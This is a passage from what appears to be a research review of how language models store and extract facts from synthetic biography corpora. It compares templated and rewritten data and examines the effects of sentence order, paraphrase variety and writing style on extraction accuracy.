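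The probing procedures differed slightly between the two corpora. Allen-Zhu and Li allow a small adjustment in their probes, and its rank, a measure of how much freedom it has, was twice as high on bioR as on the templated corpus. They found that larger adjustments were unnecessary on either corpus, so this difference probably did not create the similarity in the results. Given the probe results, extraction probably fails on both templated and rewritten text because the model has not linked the facts to the name.

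### Capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the capacity ratio, the number of bits of factual knowledge a model stores per parameter. They trained models of many sizes and looked for the highest ratio. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the highest ratio on bioS(N) was slightly above 2. It was slightly lower, but still about 2, on bioR and on bioS-simple, which uses a single text for each person.

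Wording seems to have little effect on this peak. Allen-Zhu and Li also built a corpus called bioD, in which invented people have numbered attributes with random strings as values. Every attribute uses the same template, "Anya Briar Forger's ID 7 is", except for the number. The peak was again at least 2 bits per parameter, even though the wording is far more repetitive than in bioS.

The comparison of bioS(N), bioS-simple and bioR is fairer than the ones on extraction, because the experimenters kept the same training settings for all three. But the same number of exposures involves very different amounts of repetition:

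| Corpus | Texts per person | Passes needed for 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| bioS(N) | New text at each exposure | Less than 1 |
| bioR | 40 | 25 |
| bioS-simple | 1 | 1,000 |

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the small loss on bioS-simple to capacity the model uses for sentence structure. If Anya's biography always has "She spent her early years in" before her birth city, a model can predict the text better by remembering that her biography uses this phrase. On bioS(N), the program picks a new template each time, so remembering the last one doesn't help.

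For bioS-simple, the program chooses each person's text from about 9.3 trillion combinations of templates and sentence orders, so the phrasing carries 43 bits per person, compared with 47.6 for the facts. If a model had a fixed amount of space and used it equally for both, the facts would get only a little over half of it, and the peak would be nearer 1 bit per parameter than 2. The peak fell only slightly. The space taken by phrasing plausibly explains why it fell, but not why it fell so little. Perhaps the models favor facts over phrasing when space is short, or perhaps the phrasing does not take its space entirely from the facts.

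For bioR, the explanation is Llama's irrelevant additions. The corpus is 22 GB for a million people, or about 22,000 characters per person. A model that reaches the peak ratio with a million people has fewer than 30 million parameters, so it can hold only a tiny part of that text. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that rewriting a corpus 40 times, with different invented details each time, does not require a model 40 times as large.

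Repetition might also contribute to the loss on bioR. Each version Llama wrote appears 25 times, so a model can gain something by memorizing its wording, as it can on bioS-simple. The comparison with bioS(N) does not separate the effect of repetition from that of the details Llama added, such as husbands and hobbies. A templated corpus with 40 fixed versions per person would help, because it would have the same repetition without those details.

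The loss on bioR is greater in small models, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that these have more trouble understanding varied English. Part of the loss may come from how Allen-Zhu and Li count parameters, because they leave out those for tokens the corpus never uses. The bioS biographies use only 3,275 of the roughly 50,000 tokens available, so a model that normally has 124 million parameters counts as having 88 million. Llama's prose almost certainly uses many more distinct tokens, so the same model would count as larger on bioR, and its capacity ratio would be lower even if it had stored the same facts. This would affect small models most, because token parameters make up a larger share of their total.

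Models with similar capacity ratios can differ in how many of their stored facts they can use. On bioS-simple, a model can store close to 2 bits per parameter yet answer almost no questions about held-out people, because each person has only one text. On bioS(N), Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models with questions about half of the people and found that the models could extract most of what they had stored about the other half. Only models right at their capacity limit had noticeably lower total accuracy than in the memorisation test, by a factor of 1.2. They ran this check on bioS(N) alone. Models trained on 40 Llama versions per person would probably pass it too, given how much variety helped in 2023, but the capacity ratio on bioR is not itself evidence that models can extract the facts.

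### Findings that rest on templates alone

Allen-Zhu and Li also studied what models can do with stored facts. For both corpora, they fine-tuned the models from the extraction experiments on questions that ask for two facts at once, such as a person's employer and city of work, or for part of a fact, such as the year of birth. On bioS with five shuffled entries per person, the models answered the two-fact questions almost perfectly.

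For their negative results, however, the experimenters relied on bioS, because they could control its sentence order. In one test, they ranked the 100 majors and asked the model whether one person's major ranks above another's. After fine-tuning with 50,000 people, a model that had to answer immediately was right 53.9% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 50.5%. Accuracy was 99.6% when the model was trained to state the two majors before answering and did so in the test. Another negative result is that models can almost never name a person from that person's details if the name always comes first in the training text, however varied the biographies are.

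Templates are a reasonable choice for these experiments, because a model that fails on clean text stating each fact in several ways seems unlikely to succeed on less regular prose about the same people. But Llama's biographies sometimes repeat part of the name after most of the facts, which might help a model to name a person from a description. The last sentence of Pratt's biography begins "Nicole currently lives in Cincinnati", whereas an ordinary bioS biography gives the name only at the start. The repetition probably makes little difference, because the model can copy "Nicole" from the first sentence without recalling anything about her. When Allen-Zhu and Li used templated biographies with the full name in every sentence, accuracy on naming the person was still close to zero.

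## How does sentence order change what a fact is attached to?

With templates, an experimenter can reorder the sentences without changing anything else. Allen-Zhu and Li did this for the 100,000 people in bioS. If the facts always come in the same order, a model tends to attach each fact to the ones before it rather than to the person's name.

### From the name to the neighbouring facts

In Anya Briar Forger's only biography, her name and the facts that follow it predict "Meta Platforms" equally reliably, but her name is furthest from those words.

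A model of this kind uses attention to give each earlier token a weight, and these weights affect what the model stores as well as what it predicts. According to Zucchet and colleagues, if the model attends to the name while predicting an employer, training on a wrong prediction corrects what the model has stored about that name. If it attends to other tokens, the correction is spread over those instead. A model that attends to the birth date and university will therefore attach the employer to them.

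Allen-Zhu and Li call this "flawed logic", and it fails when a question gives only the name. The model could in principle recite the biography until it reached the employer, but the fine-tuning questions train it to answer immediately.

The position probe shows this pattern on bioS single. Just before the birth city, university and major, the probe identifies the employer 1.2% to 2.4% of the time, compared with 1.5% for always guessing the most common employer. Just before the employer appears, accuracy rises to 99.5%. Scores on questions about held-out people follow the same pattern. The model gets 33% of birth dates right, but only 2.3% of universities, 4.0% of majors and 1.1% of employers.

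Even 33% is low for a fact that directly follows the name. The probe can recover the birth month almost perfectly once the model has also processed a phrase such as "was born on". Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that such phrases can make a fact easier to recover, and suggest that the model associates the date with the sentence's structure. Each person has only one birth-date sentence in this corpus, so the date may be attached partly to that sentence's wording.

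### One shuffle and five shuffles

Shuffling each person's sentences once lowers average extraction accuracy from 9.7% to 4.4%. Anya's biography may now give her major, then her city of work, then her birth date, but the order is the same in every pass, so whatever comes before her employer still predicts it perfectly.

The fixed order has one advantage, which is that the birth date directly follows the name for everyone. After the shuffle, it does so for only about one person in six. The scores for the other attributes imply that accuracy on birth dates fell from 33% to about 2% or less.

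This drop is larger than the change of position would suggest. If the model could still answer for a third of the people whose birth date comes first, it would be right about 5.5% of the time. Fine-tuning probably explains the rest. Fine-tuning questions can teach a model to retrieve a fact from a name only if the fact is already attached to the name for many of the people they ask about. Otherwise the model has to memorise most of the answers, which does not help it answer questions about other people.

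The probe results fit this explanation. At the first point in a shuffled biography, the probe identifies the birth city for 19.2% of people and the employer for 21.4%. For one person in six, the fact being probed comes next in the text, and the probe nearly always identifies it. If the probe could only guess for everyone else, it would score about 19% on birth city and 18% on employer. So for most people, the probe can recover almost nothing from the name alone.

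Average accuracy rises to 70% when each person has five texts that shuffle the same six sentences. The sentences themselves haven't changed, so the improvement must come from their order. A fact is now a fully reliable clue to the employer only if it precedes it in all five texts. The name always does, because the program puts it in whichever sentence comes first. The birth date does for only one person in 32, because each shuffle has an even chance of putting it after the employer. A model could learn a separate clue for each text, but the name works for all of them.

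Rewording helps less than shuffling. Five differently worded biographies of each person, all in the fixed order, give an average accuracy of 41%, and the improvement is mostly near the start of the text. Accuracy is only 10.2% on employers, and on city of work it is no better than always answering "New York", so the other four attributes must average about 55%. With both rewording and shuffling, the overall average is 96.6%.

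The table compares the probe's accuracy on employers, at the first or second of its six points, with Allen-Zhu and Li's scores on questions about held-out people.

| Version of bioS | Employer, early probe | Employer, questions | City of work, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| single | 1% | 1.1% | 13.8% |
| single + permute1 | 21% | 3.5% | 13.7% |
| single + permute5 | 97% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| single + fullname | 53% | 50.5% | 14.1% |
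| multi5 | 6% | 10.2% | 13.8% |
| multi5 + fullname | 98% | 91.9% | 26.8% |
| multi5 + permute | 100% | 95.1% | 98.7% |

A bad sentence order does less harm when other people's biographies are varied. Adding the second group of 100,000 people raised accuracy on those with one shuffled biography to 86.8%. The gain was smaller when Allen-Zhu and Li kept the original people's sentences in the fixed order. A single shuffled biography is therefore a poor source of facts when the corpus contains only such biographies, but not necessarily when the corpus is more varied.

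### Repeating the full name

Replacing every pronoun with the person's full name produces much of the improvement that shuffling the sentences does. With one biography per person in the fixed order, it raises accuracy on employers from 1.1% to 50.5%. With five biographies, accuracy rises from 10.2% to 91.9%, close to the 95.1% that shuffling achieves.

This is a little surprising, because Anya's birth date and university still come before her employer every time, so the shortcut is still available. But the sentence now reads "Anya Briar Forger developed her career at Meta Platforms", which puts her name much closer to her employer. The sentence is also more like the question, which contains her full name too. Either change could make the model more likely to use the name, and the experiments don't separate the two.

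Repeating the name helps much less with the city of work, which depends on the employer and always comes right after it. With five biographies, accuracy on the city reaches only 26.8%, against 98.7% with shuffling.

Once the biographies' sentences are shuffled and reworded, repeating the person's name does not improve accuracy on employers, which is 95.1% without repetition and 93.7% with it. Zucchet and colleagues, whose corpus has both repeated names and random order, expect that pronouns would do almost as well after the first mention, but they have not tested this. They did compare training with and without random order, and concluded that random order was "crucial".

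Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether left-to-right prediction causes the problem by using a model that sees the text on both sides of a hidden word and has to fill it in. This model was less sensitive to the order of the facts, but after fine-tuning it could extract little except birth dates and majors. The best clue to "Bellevue" is the "WA" next to it, so training does little to connect the city to a person. The parts of a birth date do not predict one another, and many majors are a single word, so those facts have no such clue beside them.

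### What shuffling leaves in place

Shuffling sentences does not change the order of the tokens inside a value. A birth date in bioS is always written as month, day and year. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on five shuffled biographies per person almost always gave the correct month when asked for it alone, but gave the correct day only 82.3% of the time. In slides for their 2025 conference presentation, they report 20% accuracy for the year alone, although the model states the full date correctly 100% of the time. The model seems to need the preceding month and day to produce the year.

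Shuffling also leaves the name at the front. In 2023 experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li asked models to name a person from that person's details, using ten kinds of question. The hardest gave only a birth date, and the easiest gave all six facts and asked for just the first name. With 100,000 people and only 67,200 possible birth dates, many people share a date, so even a model that had memorized every biography would name the intended person from the date alone only about half the time. All six facts together almost always identify one person.

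Accuracy on held-out people was nevertheless close to zero for every kind of question. Neither mixed training nor a larger experiment with up to five million people, new biographies at every exposure and models 5.5 times the size improved it.

The reason is much the same as for the employers. When the name opens the biography, the model has to predict it before reading anything about the person. The model therefore gets a lot of practice predicting "October 2, 1996" from "Anya Briar Forger" and none predicting the name from the date.

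Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by changing where the name appears. In one corpus, Anya's biography begins "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and gives her name in the second sentence. In others, the name first appears in the third sentence or in the last, "The person's name is Anya Briar Forger". Models trained on these corpora did better at naming people. Fine-tuning on reversed questions about half of the people had not helped with the other half, so the order during pretraining is what matters.

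Moving the name to the end would probably make ordinary questions about Anya harder, because a model that reads her employer before her name can't use the name to predict the employer. A corpus meant to support both directions would need some texts in each order. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend adding reversed versions of important documents to the training data.

They also tested GPT-4 in 2023 on texts it had almost certainly seen. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. The gap was narrower on Wikipedia biographies, where it scored 99% when giving a birth date from a name and 42% when giving a name from details about the person, with half marks for partly correct answers. The gap may be narrower because texts about celebrities state facts in many orders.

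Those scores are for direct answers from a 2023 model. Even then, GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by working out the verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. Each step goes in a direction common in its training data, because verse numbers appear both before and after the verses.

Later corpora mostly keep the name first. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, all five templates for birth dates begin with the name. The corpus of Zucchet and colleagues also puts the name before every value, which suits a test of recall but doesn't train the model to identify the person from the facts.

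### Position in ordinary documents

All of these experiments except the GPT-4 tests use small models trained from scratch on very regular text. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, looked for the same effect in larger models already pretrained on a large amount of text. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on new documents and on questions about some of them, then tested it with questions about the rest.

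One of their corpora describes 3,000 invented people, giving nine facts about each in the same order and with the same template. They moved the birthday sentence to different places in the biographies and trained a separate model for each place. Accuracy on birthdays dropped sharply once the sentence was no longer at the start. They did the same with the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, and accuracy fell again. Because they moved the same sentence each time, the drop cannot be due to later sentences containing harder facts.

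On the original articles, the model correctly answered 40.9% of questions about the first sentence, 6.3% of those about the second, and between 8% and 12% of those about later ones. Some of this difference is probably because the later facts are harder, since an opening sentence often says who made the film and when.

The model had memorised the articles almost perfectly. But when it had to produce the moved sentence without the text that normally came before it, it did worse the further back the sentence had been. This is good evidence that it had attached the sentence to the preceding text, as the bioS models do. A model with 70 billion parameters did better overall but still dropped from 65.3% on first sentences to 27.2% on second ones. In the version published in 2025, Saito and colleagues report that every model they studied had trouble with facts in the middle or at the end of a document.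 (Facts in a prompt are a separate matter, although *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) finds that the first-mentioned fact is the easiest to reach there too.)

Saito and colleagues mixed questions with documents throughout fine-tuning, and a fact's position in the document still mattered. But in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on bioS, mixed training produced high accuracy even on biographies in a fixed order. The two studies differ in model, corpus and length of training, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

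Shuffling also had inconsistent effects. On the Wikipedia articles, using a new sentence order at each exposure raised average accuracy from 14.9% to 24.4%. On the invented biographies, it gave the lowest accuracy of the methods Saito and colleagues compared. They suspect that the model had not trained long enough to learn the shuffled text. Shuffling removes the easy clues, so it may only help with enough training.

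Replacing some input tokens with random ones can also discourage reliance on the preceding text. Saito and colleagues did this while training the model to predict the original next token. On the Wikipedia articles, this worked better than shuffling, with an average of 30.4%.

*KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of this method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and four sets of documents, one of them about fictitious companies. Random replacement raised average accuracy from 17.6% to 27.7%. A version that hides mainly the informative words reached only 19.6%, possibly because those words include names, and hiding a name removes the clue that a later question will provide. Although the experiments keep the text in its original order, they support the same explanation, that a model that cannot depend on the exact preceding words stores facts in a form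 it can retrieve when asked about them.

### The order a language model chooses

In a rewritten corpus, the language model decides the order. Allen-Zhu and Li report that bioR biographies typically begin with the full name and that the order of the six facts varies, but they give no counts. The four biographies they print have these orders:

| Person | Order of the facts |
|---|---|
| Anya Briar Forger | Employer, university, major, birth date, birth city, city of work |
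| Nicole Kevin Pratt | Employer, birth date, birth city, university, major, city of work |
| Johnathan Charles Wade | Employer, birth date, birth city, university, major, city of work |
| Hunter Bennett Kenny | Major, university, birth city, birth date, employer, city of work |

The four examples don't look like random shuffles, though they are too few to characterise 100,000 biographies and may not be typical. All four end with the city of work, which would happen by chance about once in 1,300 tries, and two have the same order throughout. The facts about birth are always next to each other, as are the two about education. Llama's ordering seems to follow the conventions of a short professional profile. It did not come from the instructions, since the three published prompts all begin with the university and end with the birth date.

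If this is representative, sentence order varies less in bioR than in a shuffled templated corpus with the same number of texts. Some shortcuts would remain even with several biographies per person. For instance, a model could often predict the city of work from all the other facts about the person.

A language model that paraphrases an existing text can keep the original order, whereas Llama started from a list of facts and had to put them in order. Saito and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each Wikipedia article in four ways. Their prompt asked for varied sentence order, but the order hardly changed. Training on the rewritten articles as well as the originals raised accuracy from 40.9% to 58.1% on first sentences, but only from 10.7% to 13.2% on sentences in sixth place or later.

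Allen-Zhu and Li recommend prompts that encourage a language model to shuffle sentences when it rewrites training data. The ChatGPT result suggests checking whether the model has done so. A program can shuffle sentences more reliably, but only if each one makes sense alone. In Anya's bioR biography, "She later moved to Menlo Park" depends on the sentence before it, which says where she grew up.

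## How much variety of wording is needed, and does style matter?

A corpus of biographies can vary in how many templates it uses, how many differently worded entries each person has, and how many registers the entries come in, such as news reports and fiction. It can have a lot of one kind of variety and none of another. bioS single draws on about 50 templates per attribute, but each person has only one biography, and models can extract almost nothing from it. The corpus in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* has only five templates per attribute, yet the same biography of a person rarely appears twice in training.

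A large pool of templates is now easy to produce. For *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 50 templates per attribute after seeing three of Allen-Zhu and Li's as examples. The researchers had it write about a man because a program can change both "his" and "him" to "her" but can't easily do the reverse. The corpus is still templated and written in a single register.

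Corpora written entirely by language models now often vary the register as well. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines 18 document types with six registers, three lengths and four ways of introducing the fact, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. It uses about 500 of the 1,296 possible combinations for each fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) spreads its invented facts over blog posts, news items, advertisements and forum replies, with an average length of about 20 tokens.

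| Corpus | Templates in the pool | Versions | Registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| bioS single | About 50 per attribute | 1 per person | One |
| bioS multi5 | About 50 per attribute | 5 per person | One |
| bioR multi5 | None | 5 per person | Mostly short profiles |
| Zucchet and colleagues | 25 per attribute | New at each exposure | One |
| *Data Mixing* | 5 per attribute | New at each exposure | One |
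| Li and colleagues | 50 per style | 5 per person and style | Newspapers, scientific reports, social media, novels |
| *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* | None | 200 to 300 per entity and language | Blogs, news, advertisements, forums |
| *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* | None | About 500 per fact | Six |

### Separating a fact from its sentence

In bioS single, the wording alone is enough to identify almost anyone. Before a model predicts Anya Briar Forger's employer, it has read one phrase from each of the sets for birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These sets allow 46 × 49 × 49 × 52 × 47 combinations, or about 270 million, so almost all of the 100,000 people have a unique combination. A model could therefore predict "Meta Platforms" from the phrasing without using Anya's name or any fact about her.

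Rewording makes the combination of phrases in an entry a less useful clue. If Anya has five entries, the model would have to learn five combinations, whereas it can use her name to predict her employer in all five. If the order is fixed, it can also use the facts that come before her employer, which is why rewording alone raises average extraction from 9.7% to only 41%, and shuffling is also needed to reach 96.6%. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried translating entries into French, and accuracy rose to about 40%. They give no details, but the similarity to the result for five English rewordings would make sense if the translations kept the facts in order.

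Shuffling without rewording has the opposite weakness. When each person has five shuffled copies of the same six sentences, the position probe identifies the employer from the start of the biography for 97% of people, but the major for only 72.5% and the birth city for 58%. Anya's birth city still follows "She spent her early years in" in all five copies, so the model may link Princeton to the combination of her name and that phrase, while a question contains only her name. The probe may do better on employers because the city of work depends on the employer, so storing the employer helps the model predict two differently worded sentences in each biography.

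### How many versions are enough?

The probe also gives some idea of how the gain grows with the number of versions. The table shows how often the probe identifies a fact's first token before the biography has stated any attribute.

| What varies | Texts per person | Birth city | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5.9% | About 1% |
| Wording | 2 | 70.7% | 3.0% |
| Wording | 5 | 44.6% | 5.5% |
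| Order | 1 | 19.2% | 21.4% |
| Order | 2 | 52.1% | 61.6% |
| Order | 5 | 58.0% | 97.0% |
| Wording and order | 2 | 99.9% | 93.3% |
| Wording and order | 5 | 100% | 99.9% |

When both wording and order vary, two texts per person do nearly as well as five. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that more versions help more, and most of their results support this, but the probe finds the birth city less often with five reworded texts than with two. The paper gives no margin of error, so this difference may be due to chance.

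These experiments don't show whether the size of the template pool matters. Zucchet and colleagues believe that variety across the whole corpus is necessary, but they did not try other pool sizes. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) held the pool fixed and changed only the number of templates per fact. They used 100 facts, each a pair of tokens, and 10 templates, each a random process that generates filler around two slots. Every fact appeared about equally often in training, but in one to nine of the templates. They then tested the model on facts in templates where it had never seen them.

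With only one or two templates per fact, the model recalled facts almost perfectly in familiar templates but usually failed in new ones, and longer training did not help. The exception was a design in which the fact always occupied the same two positions, where low variety only delayed recall in new templates. After about 3,000 training steps, an intermediate number of templates worked best, and the models with the most templates needed longer to catch up, so an experimenter who stops early could wrongly conclude that extra templates do harm.

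Behnia and colleagues also tried to repair a model trained with low variety. They used highly varied data to retrain only its last layer, which turns the internal state into a prediction. This helped very little, so the fault was in the internal state. The small model is very different from a real language model, but the result fits the failure of fine-tuning on bioS single, where training on questions came too late to change how the model had stored the facts.

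Estimates of how many paraphrases a pretrained model needs to learn a fact differ widely. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) reports that accuracy on facts about companies begins to level off at around three paraphrases per fact. That method trains the model on instructions rather than plain documents, which probably lowers the number, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that variety matters little when training includes questions. *SPA* (2026) reports that five rewritten samples per Wikipedia passage were too few. Accuracy was 58.2% with five samples and higher with 27, and the paper tested up to 3,200. But a passage contains many facts, and a sample may leave some of them out, so five samples may state a particular fact fewer than five times.

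*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* notes that five versions were enough for Allen-Zhu and Li, and says it uses more to resemble natural text. So the hundreds of documents in some recent corpora don't show that a model needs that many.

Model size and training settings also matter. Lee and colleagues found that repeating a single text helped up to about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted and its scores fell sharply. With nine paraphrases, scores kept improving until about 40 exposures. Only models with at least 7 billion parameters benefited in this way; at 1 billion, paraphrasing was slightly harmful. The benefit also depended on batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its parameters. On questions that require inference, a large batch protected the model about as well as paraphrases did, probably because it mixed in more general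 text. On direct factual questions, larger batches barely helped models trained on the repeated text, but paraphrases helped the larger models at small batch sizes. Two groups could therefore reach different conclusions about paraphrasing because they used different models, batch sizes or questions.

Adding a new format can even reduce recall. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, a model of 35 million parameters trained on biographies of 15,000 people recalled 83.8% of the facts when it had to continue a biography. When the training data also stated the same facts as questions and answers, this fell to 18.8%, although the model answered nearly all the questions correctly. Recall in biographies was 51.5% when the experimenters gave the two formats entirely separate vocabularies, which shows that sharing words between the formats had made the loss larger.

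The proposed explanation is that the formats compete for limited capacity, but this is hard to reconcile with Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity ratio of 2 bits per parameter. At that ratio, the model should be able to store about 70 million bits, while the facts about all 15,000 people come to less than a million bits if each person has about as many facts as those in bioS. The competition may depend more on how training proceeds than on a shortage of space.

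### When some people have more biographies than others

The number of versions a person needs also depends on what the corpus contains about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people with five varied entries each to a corpus of 100,000 people with one entry each. Accuracy on the people with one entry rose from 4.4% to 86.8% on bioS and from 10.0% to 76.3% on bioR, although the fine-tuning questions covered only the people with five.

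The text about the sparsely documented people was unchanged and now made up only a sixth of the entries. (The appendix gives that share to the well-documented people, apparently by mistake.) Better fine-tuning questions can't explain the improvement either, because the results hardly changed when the experimenters fine-tuned on half of the sparsely documented people and tested on the other half.

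The difference must therefore arise in pretraining. The probes support this, because facts about everyone else are easier to recover from the name when the corpus includes the well-documented people. This is probably because the model processes all biographies with the same parameters. To predict the employers of people with five varied entries, it has to learn to rely on the name, and it then does the same with any entry that looks similar.

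The gain depends on how similar the two groups' biographies are. It shrank when the sparsely documented people's sentences stayed in a fixed order, and also when their entries repeated the full name in every sentence but the other group's did not. When both groups had biographies written by Llama with full names throughout, accuracy reached 82.2%.

Mixing bioR single half and half with Wikipedia and books did not help, and Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that only varied data of a similar form does. However, the model may not have learned much from the general text. If the run was as long as their other bioR runs, the model would have trained on about 3.7 billion tokens of general text, out of roughly 4 billion (16 GB) available. Each Wikipedia article would have appeared about once, but each invented biography hundreds of times. A longer run might have given a different result.

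These results make it harder to interpret tests on a corpus that mixes templated and rewritten entries. Suppose half the people have five Llama biographies each and the other half have one templated biography each. A high score on the templated half would be weak evidence about templates, because training on the Llama half could have raised it. To compare the two kinds of text, an experimenter should train a separate model on each.

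Allen-Zhu and Li did not combine bioS with bioR in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over from one to the other. Probably only some of it would, since even a difference in sentence order reduced the benefit. An experimenter who can produce varied entries for only some people should therefore write those entries in the same form as everyone else's.

### News, novels and social media

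In 2024, Li and colleagues tested the effect of style using texts that contradict each other about the same person, unlike those in the experiments above. They gave each of 1,000 invented people two contradictory sets of facts and presented each set in a different style, such as that of a newspaper or a novel. Each set appeared in five of the 50 GPT-4 templates for its style. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B for five passes over the biographies.

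The test uses pairs of short statements, s_A and s_B, one for each version of a fact. The preference score is the share of N pairs in which the model gives the higher probability to the version from style A:

Pr(A, B) = (1/N) Σ 1[p(s_A) > p(s_B)],

where the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

| Style A against style B | Average of five attributes | Birth date | Employer |
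|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, novels | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Newspapers, social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Scientific reports, novels | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Scientific reports, social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
| Newspapers, scientific reports | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| Social media, novels | 50.2% | 52.9% | 45.8% |
| Correct spelling, poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |

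The model preferred the formal styles, much more strongly for birth dates than for anything else. Without birth dates, the score for newspapers against social media drops from 60.7% to 56.5%. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with statements in the style of a novel, newspapers still beat novels by 64.8% to 35.2%. They conclude that the test's style makes no significant difference, which is true of the average, but the score for birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0% and that for majors rose from 63.7% to 83.5%.

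Several models showed this preference. Pythia-6.9B favored newspapers over social media in 77.3% of cases, and two Chinese models trained on translated templates did so in 57.2% and 60.1%. The preference was stronger in larger Pythia models. Even when texts did not contradict each other, LLaMA-2 learned facts faster from newspaper and scientific styles.

Some of the preference could come from sentence order, which may vary with style. In the published example of novel style, the name comes after both the birth date and the birth city. Order is less of a concern for spelling, because the published examples of good and poor spelling put the name in the same place.

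Li and colleagues explain the preference by consistency. Newspaper reports in the pretraining data usually agree with other texts and novels often do not, so a model may learn to give more weight to text in newspaper style. They first tested this with artificial sources. Biographies began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, extra biographies without a source supported one group more often than the other. The test covered only the remaining people, who had two contradictory versions, one from each group, and no extra biographies. The model showed no preference when the two groups had equal support, but when one group had more, it preferred that group's version.

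The same method changed the preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when both styles had equal support, and it reversed when novels had nine times as much support as newspapers. Sentence order can't account for the reversal. The experiment doesn't prove that the original preference came from consistency in the pretraining data, because Li and colleagues didn't have the resources to alter that data and pretrain again.

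A model trained from scratch on a single corpus can't have an inherited preference for one style of writing. It starts from random parameters, so it has no earlier evidence that, for example, newspapers are more reliable than novels. It might learn one style faster because the sentences are simpler, or develop a preference if one style agrees more often with the rest of the corpus, but both causes would come from the experimenter's choice of training text. The 2023 comparison of bioS and bioR is therefore free of inherited preferences. In experiments that add biographies to an existing model, the model already has preferences from its earlier training, and may treat a list of stock sentences differently from polished prose as a result.

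Later studies have used conflicting facts for other purposes. *Where Knowledge Collides* has 1,000 people with contradictory biographies and 1,000 without, all written like Wikipedia articles, so style does not vary. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) puts the contradictory facts in the prompt instead of the training data and compares the model's answers with and without a named source. An experimenter can remove a source label without changing the rest of the text, which is impossible with a style.

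### Rewriting real documents

Researchers also rewrite real documents to teach models new facts, and recent work of this kind suggests that varied wording alone is not enough. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on rewrites of 265 long stories, totaling up to 700 million tokens. It tested plain paraphrasing, a method that writes about relations between the characters and things in a story, and one in which the model first generates its own rewriting strategies. All three brought diminishing returns, and combining them hardly helped.

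Han and colleagues suspect that the paraphrases varied in style but repeated the same topics, while the texts about relations covered more topics in much the same style. This problem does not arise in bioS, where every biography states all six facts, but a rewriting of a long story has to be selective. When they told the language model to focus each rewriting on a particular question, the texts became more varied and accuracy improved faster as they added more texts.

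Questions and answers helped too. When they were mixed equally with rewritten documents, accuracy kept improving up to 700 million tokens and reached 67.0%, compared with 65.3% for a system that looks up relevant passages for each question. With the focused rewritings, accuracy was 68.2%. Even questions about unrelated medical documents made the rewritten stories more useful, so part of the benefit seems to come from practice in recalling facts, which rewording alone doesn't provide.

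Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, counted how many facts remain when a language model rewrites Wikipedia. Rewriting passages in four styles preserved 73.0% of a sample of facts, and a method with five kinds of prompt preserved 77.0%. The lost facts were often minor people and places, table rows, and exact dates, which the rewritten text reduced to a year. Their own method, which extracts individual facts and then has a language model write about each one, preserved 85.1%. The paraphrasing prompt that Pulivarthi and colleagues used forbids omissions, but only a count like this can show whether the language model left anything out.

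Wang and colleagues also compared training on more versions of each fact with training on more facts. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model the same amount of further training on different selections of text, then tested it on PopQA, a set of questions about real people, places and works.

| Further training | Accuracy on PopQA |
|---|---|
| None | 23.06% |
| Half of the facts, with more questions about each | 24.84% |
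| All facts, one question about each | 25.72% |
| All facts, several questions about each | 27.03% |
| All facts, in several formats | 29.80% |

Several questions per fact worked better than one, and several formats worked better still. But extra questions did not make up for leaving out half of the facts. The gains were largest for obscure subjects. For subjects whose Wikipedia pages get 100 to 1,000 views a month, the model scored 20.6% after training on the fact-by-fact texts and 14.7% after training on rewritten passages. For pages with more than 10,000 views, the scores were 49.9% and 48.7%, in the same order, both slightly below the model's 50.6% without further training.

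## What follows from drawing attributes independently?

The program that generates bioS draws each attribute without regard to the person's name or other attributes. Anya Briar Forger's birthplace is therefore unrelated to her name, and her degree in Communications makes her no more likely to work at Meta than at Allstate. This attribute independence makes stored facts easy to recognise and count, and it also removes most of the regularities that let people and language models guess facts about real people.

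### Counting what a model has stored

A correct answer about Anya has to come from storage or from a lucky guess. Independence also makes it legitimate to add up the information in different attributes. For any two attributes X and Y,

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X),

where H is information in bits and H(Y | X) is what Y still adds for someone who already knows X. If the two are independent, knowing X is no help with Y, and the second term is simply H(Y). The values of K attributes for N people, with D equally likely options for each, therefore carry N × K × log₂ D bits, which is the form that Allen-Zhu and Li use in their capacity experiments. *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026) scores models by the same logic. An attribute counts as recalled if the model gives the exact value on at least four of five templates, and the score is the sum of the bits in all recalled attributes.

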